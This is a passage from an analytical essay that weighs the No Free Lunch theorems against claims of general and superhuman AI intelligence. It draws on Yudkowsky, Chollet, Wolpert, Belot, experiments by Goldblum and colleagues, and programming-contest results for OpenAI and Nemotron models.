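With 500 heads in 1,000 flips, Laplace's rule needs about 1,004.7 bits, so its generality adds less than five bits to the 1,000 needed when predicting 50% every time. With 730 heads, it saves about 154 bits compared with predicting 50%, and needs only about five more than a predictor set to the coin's bias in advance. A rule that assumes a fixed percentage does slightly better than Laplace's rule when the assumption is right, but can do far worse when the coin has a different bias. Over 1,000 flips, Laplace's rule never needs over ten bits more than the best fixed percentage, even if we choose that percentage after seeing the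 results.

A repeating HTT pattern shows the value of learning the order of flips as well as their frequency. Laplace's rule, which learns only the frequency, needs about 924 bits to encode 1,000 flips of this pattern. A predictor that gives even odds on each of the first 30 flips, then spots the pattern and predicts each later flip with 99 per cent confidence, needs about 44 bits.

This scoring illustrates Yudkowsky's point, but the No Free Lunch theorems compare algorithms by measures such as error rates, on which all algorithms tie under the uniform distribution. Under this scoring, guessing 50 per cent is strictly the best policy if all sequences are equally likely, and Laplace's rule scores about four bits worse on average. The score also excludes computing time, which is negligible for Laplace's rule but unlimited for Solomonoff induction.

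### Humans and chimpanzees

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, criticised Chollet's use of the theorem in a comment that Yudkowsky quotes. He describes the theorem as the trivial statement that nothing beats brute-force search on random instances of an optimisation problem, and says that citing it to claim anything useful about the limits of AI is "not a promising sign". Planning a courier's delivery route is not a random instance in this sense, because similar routes usually have similar lengths.

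Yudkowsky tests arguments against superhuman intelligence by asking whether they would also show that humans cannot greatly outperform chimpanzees. Humans do no better than chimpanzees on a uniform average over all possible problems, yet humans have walked on the Moon. If the theorem allows a gap that large between two primates, it also allows one between humans and machines.

Yudkowsky also uses the Moon to illustrate the breadth of human learning. Evolution did not prepare humans for a vacuum, but they can still learn from experience on the Moon because it has enough in common with the Earth. For example, an electron's charge is the same each time it is measured. He accepts that humans, like everything else that learns, would fail in a universe where the past was no guide to the future.

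The test is an effective reply to anyone who relies on the theorem alone. It does not show that machines will open such a gap, and Chollet could still credit the Moon landings to accumulated culture rather than to individual brains.

### General and universal intelligence

In December 2025, Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder, he accepted part of the No Free Lunch argument, that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree around the distribution it is learning. By generality he meant that the architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He argued that human brains and AI foundation models both qualify because they are approximately Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. He also finds it amazing that brains which evolved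 for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the 747, even if Carlsen does not play chess perfectly.

The claim about Turing machines supports less than Hassabis needs. An ordinary laptop is also approximately a Turing machine, but it learns nothing until somebody installs a learning program. A machine that can run any program can't necessarily find the right one from a reasonable amount of data. The invention of chess and aircraft is better evidence of how much humans can learn.

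Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues replied in 2026 that they were not confusing the two terms, because they deny that humans have either kind of intelligence. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines. They argue that even if brains are, human memory, time and attention are finite, so humans handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

The sliver of problems with structure is certainly tiny. A problem that assigns yes or no to every 40-bit input has about a trillion answers, and almost all such problems have no description shorter than the full list, which takes up about 137 gigabytes. Any learner with less memory than that will fail on nearly all of them, whatever its design. But this count gives every possible function the same weight, which Legg and Hutter refused to do. Almost all of the functions outside the sliver are patternless lists that nobody will ever need to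 learn.

The limits on memory, time and attention are a separate matter, as is the energy argument. Hassabis already concedes part of the point about these limits in what he says about practical systems.

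## What justifies assuming structure, and what breadth costs

Defenders of general intelligence rely on the assumption that the world has structure. Critics can ask what justifies this assumption and, even if it is true, how much a finite system loses by being broad.

### Wolpert's rejoinder

Wolpert accepts that real problems may not be a uniform mixture, but he argues that this alone is not enough to choose an algorithm. In the three-input example, a prior on the four non-decreasing functions favours the algorithm that starts at input 3, by three successes to two. A prior that gives a quarter each to 010, 100, 101 and 110 is equally non-uniform, but it favours the other algorithm by four to three.

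He supports this with another theorem, which averages over priors instead of functions. If every prior $\pi$ counts equally, then by symmetry each of the $N$ possible functions has the same average probability:

$$\int \pi(f)\,d\pi = \frac{1}{N}$$

Averaging over priors gives the uniform average over problems again, so all algorithms perform equally well. Lattimore and Hutter showed that some algorithms do better under a prior that favours short programs. Wolpert regards such a simplicity prior as one more assumption and calls their result "completely consistent with NFL".

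Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, object that weighting all priors equally needs as much justification as weighting all functions equally. Wolpert puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that their algorithm beats chance, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the burden is his, because a uniform distribution makes past examples uninformative and so amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They cite the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who calls people who adopt such a prior "strongly biased" because they are certain in advance that the world is irregular.

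This is a good reply to the claim that all algorithms are equivalent. It doesn't give anyone a reason to prefer short programs.

### Limits that need no average

*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot 2020) proves limits on learning that do not depend on any distribution over problems. In the simplest case, a learner sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one at a time, and guesses each digit before seeing it. The learner succeeds if every guess is right from some point on.

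Any method succeeds on only countably many sequences (we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on) and fails on uncountably many. Once a method stops making mistakes, its guesses determine the rest of the sequence. So a finite opening is enough to determine each sequence it succeeds on, and there are only countably many finite openings.

No method is better than all the others, either. For any method, we can build another that always guesses the opposite digit. If one of them eventually predicts a sequence perfectly, the other is eventually wrong every time. Belot also quotes an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that for any learning machine, there is a regular sequence that it cannot extrapolate. We can build such a sequence by making each digit the opposite of the machine's guess. Another machine can learn both this sequence and everything the first one could learn, so there is no best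 machine.

These results rule out a universal learner that a computer could run, even in a world that contains only computable patterns. They don't show that a learner will often fail in practice. Almost all the sequences in the uncountable majority are ones that no program can generate, and Putnam designed his sequence to defeat one particular machine. When Belot allows only computable learners and computable sequences, successes and failures are equally numerous, and failures are more common only in a topological sense.

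### Doubts about Occam's razor

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) question the preference for simplicity itself. They criticise Legg and Hutter for relying on Occam's razor, saying that "simplicity" is vague and that they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely. They add that simple and complex things coexist in nature, where elementary particles combine to form planets and galaxies.

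Galaxies are weak evidence against a simple world, because a short program can produce a very intricate result. But the assumption that simple worlds are likely still lacks a foundation. Legg and Hutter's definition of simplicity is precise once a reference machine is fixed, but it doesn't justify that assumption.

Dominitz and Manski's work on missing data shows how little we could conclude without assumptions. In July 2025, 67.1 per cent of households responded to the US Current Population Survey. Suppose 60 per cent of those households answered yes to some question. If we assume nothing about the households that did not respond, the true share could be anywhere from 40 to 73 per cent, and a larger survey with the same response rate would not narrow the range. US election polls commonly have response rates below 2 per cent, so for them the range would be more than 98 percentage points wide.

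Dominitz and Manski recommend weak assumptions that people can defend, such as a limit on how far non-respondents differ from respondents. They also favour making decisions without a prior, for example by choosing the action whose worst shortfall from the best available action is smallest. But such methods require a list of possible worlds, and if the list includes every possible function, neither label is a better guess for an unseen input.

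### Hume's problem

The dispute is a version of Hume's problem of induction. To justify learning from experience, we would need either a logical proof or an appeal to experience. Logic can't provide a proof, because a future that differs from the past involves no contradiction. An appeal to experience is circular, because it relies on the kind of inference we are trying to justify. Sterkenburg and Grünwald read the No Free Lunch theorems as a mathematical version of the argument that logic can't provide a proof.

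Wolpert illustrates the problem with two professors who design search algorithms. Professor Smith's algorithms have beaten Professor Jones's on most past problems. But there are as many possible universes in which Jones starts to win as in which Smith keeps winning, even if Jones always searches at random.

Ebtekar and colleagues use a toy model to show why evolutionary testing is not enough to justify our assumptions. Each creature is born with a fixed function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same range, and it survives a day if it returns that day's input unchanged. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11, so every survivor handles those correctly. But if the original population contained every function equally often, only one survivor in 19 will return a new input correctly on the fourth day. Survivors can beat chance on new inputs only if the original population was biased.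 Ebtekar and colleagues think real populations were biased, because molecules can form simple computing machines, which makes simple functions more common than complicated ones. This plausibly explains where a simplicity bias could come from, but it relies on physics and biology that we learned by induction.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that a learning algorithm can be justified without a guarantee about the whole world, though they do not claim to have solved Hume's problem. Their reason is that many standard algorithms take both data and a *model*, a set of hypotheses that the user supplies. For example, an analyst might assume that house prices rise roughly in a straight line with floor area. The analyst can then use learning theory to show that, given enough data from the same source, the line with the smallest error on the data will predict almost as well as the best possible line.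 If no line fits house prices, the predictions will be poor because of the analyst's assumption, not the algorithm.

Cross-validation has the same kind of justification. If one of the candidate methods predicts well, cross-validation will probably keep it and anti-cross-validation will probably reject it. Wolpert objects that proofs of such guarantees usually count errors over all inputs, including those in the training data, and that a guarantee about unseen inputs requires an assumption about the prior. The proofs also assume that future cases come from the same source as past ones, and justifying that assumption is Hume's problem of induction on a smaller scale. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that each local assumption needs its own justification, and that this may lead to an endless regress.

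Narrow systems and human experts have the same problem. AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures by training on known ones. Countless functions fit all of those known structures but give different predictions for the next protein, and specialising in proteins doesn't tell us which function is right. If the lack of an ultimate justification made general intelligence impossible, it would make AlphaFold and human scientists impossible too.

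Designers can give a specialized system a model that suits its domain, but a system that enters unfamiliar domains has to find its own models. The whole system is still a fixed rule for turning data into predictions, so its bias will fail on some problems. It can work across language, images and proteins if those domains share enough structure for one bias to suit them all.

### Evidence of shared structure

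In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) looked for structure shared by different kinds of data, using experiments they first published in 2023. They took tables of data on subjects such as clicks and airline delays, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per feature, and trained convolutional networks on the images. The networks predicted well, even though they are designed for photographs, in which neighbouring pixels are related, and the order of columns in a table means nothing.

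Goldblum and colleagues explain most of this performance with a bound on the error of any model $h$ that can be compressed. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its error on new data from the same source exceeds its error on $n$ training examples by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{K(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $K(h)$ is the length of the model's description in bits, in a language chosen before seeing the data. For a network that compresses to 10,000 bits and has a million examples, this is about six percentage points. The bound also holds for patternless data, but there no short model will fit the training examples in the first place. The fact that compressible networks did fit the tables is therefore evidence that the tables have structure.

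Another experiment tested whether language models prefer simple sequences before they have seen any data. Goldblum and colleagues had versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, generate 100,000 sequences of 100 binary digits. They measured each sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated.

| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
|---|---|
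| Uniform distribution | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2 (base size) | 98.00 |
| Trained GPT-2 (base size) | 60.81 |
| Trained GPT-2 (large size) | 46.34 |

The untrained network's preference for simplicity is statistically clear but tiny. Training on text produced almost all of the trained network's preference, so this experiment is better evidence about what networks learn from real data than about a bias in their design.

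Goldblum and colleagues also answer Edmonds, who argued that choosing the right algorithm for each problem is usually no easier than solving the problem. They calculate that with 20,000 held-out examples, we could pick the best of 100 million models and be 99 per cent sure that its error on new data is within 3.4 percentage points of its measured error. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. But somebody would have to train all 100 million models, so the main requirement is computing power.

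One experiment combined two image classifiers to measure how much accuracy a system loses by handling both small and large datasets. GoogLeNet, a small network, correctly classified 75.2 per cent of images in CIFAR-100, a small dataset, and 69.8 per cent in the much larger ImageNet. ViT-B/16, a larger network, scored 48.1 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 81.1 per cent on ImageNet. A combination that relied on GoogLeNet unless ViT-B/16 fitted the data better scored 72.0 and 81.1 per cent. It was about three percentage points less accurate than GoogLeNet on CIFAR-100 and matched ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, but it had to run both networks.

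Later experiments trained networks without any real data. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) reports that training on the output of random computations helps models with real text and code, and that performance improves with scale. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, trained two networks together from random starting points. The first writes short programs, and the second learns to predict their output. The first is rewarded when the output builds on what the second has recently been learning.

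Cowsik and colleagues then tested the predicting network on text, images, speech, melodies and DNA. Its prediction error fell steadily as they used more computing power, at rates comparable to those of networks trained on the real data, although DNA didn't fit the common pattern. The researchers used some real text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. A similar rate of improvement doesn't mean the network predicts text as well as one trained on text.

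Performance improved much more slowly with training on programs drawn from a fixed simplicity prior than with this method, even though the prior covered the same programs. A prior that includes every computable pattern may be enough for an ideal learner with unlimited computing power, but a learner with limited computing power also needs well-chosen training data.

### General systems and specialists

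Goldfeder and colleagues argue that broad competence takes a lot of computation as well as a lot of learning. Many planning problems are intractable in the worst case, but an agent built for a narrow range of environments can avoid the worst cases by exploiting features specific to that range. A broad agent can use the same shortcuts if it recognises which kind of environment it is in, but recognising it also takes computation.

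In 2024, OpenAI entered a system called o1-ioi in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest with a maximum score of 600. The system was a version of OpenAI's o1 model with extra training on programming and a hand-designed procedure for choosing which solutions to submit. It scored 213. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that o3, a later model without this procedure, scored 395.64 on the same problems with the same limit of 50 submissions per problem, which was above the gold medal threshold of about 360. During training, o3 had learned to write slow but reliable programs to check its faster ones.

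The more general system, o3, won, but OpenAI trained it with much more computing power than it used for o1. The result therefore doesn't refute the claim that specialising helps when the budget is fixed.

Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, provide evidence for that claim. They gave two of NVIDIA's Nemotron models further training on contest problems and compared them with the originals and with other models. These are the average scores on IOI 2025 from a single attempt, as a percentage of the maximum:

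| Model | Extra contest training by Ficek and colleagues | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | No | 21.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-CC | Yes | 48.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | No | 45.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC | Yes | 50.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | No | 66.0% |

The extra training more than doubled the small model's score and put Nano-CC ahead of the original Ultra, which uses about 18 times as many parameters at a time. Goldfeder and colleagues would predict this. But Ultra gained only about five points from a shorter version of the training, and GLM-5.2, a general model, beat both specialists. The specialists had also learned from solutions written by another general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored 55.3 per cent.

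Ficek and colleagues then built a version of Ultra specifically for IOI 2026. Under the contestants' limits on time and submissions, it scored 535.4 out of 600 in an unofficial run, while the best human scored 498.27. So specialising can still produce the strongest contest system, but here it was the last stage in training a general model.

### The step to an intelligence explosion

In a 2017 essay, Chollet used the No Free Lunch theorem to help argue that an intelligence explosion is impossible. But the theorem doesn't limit how quickly an AI could find a better design for the problems that actually occur, because it only describes performance averaged over all possible functions. Designing AI is also a structured problem, since otherwise human researchers could not have made progress on it.

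The clearest example of Yudkowsky's point that a learner may not need much experience is AlphaGo Zero, which he discusses in the MIRI reply. After three days of playing against itself, it was far better at Go than any human. Go is a favourable case, because a program can generate as many games as it needs and the rules determine who has won. But AI research depends on experiments that can take a lot of computing time.

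Chollet's argument about bottlenecks is stronger. Yudkowsky accepts that the slower parts of the research process would reduce the gains from speeding up the others. He guesses that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster, progress might speed up by a factor of only 50, partly because experiments would still take time. But that would still be an enormous change.

The size of the gain also depends on how much of the work an AI can take over. Suppose the work has to be done in sequence, and an AI does a quarter of it instantly while the rest takes as long as before. The whole process would be $1/(1-0.25)$, or about 1.33, times as fast. If the AI did 90 per cent of the work, the process would be ten times as fast. Even then, an explosion would require each generation of AI to keep finding improvements of similar value, which doing a large share of the work doesn't guarantee.
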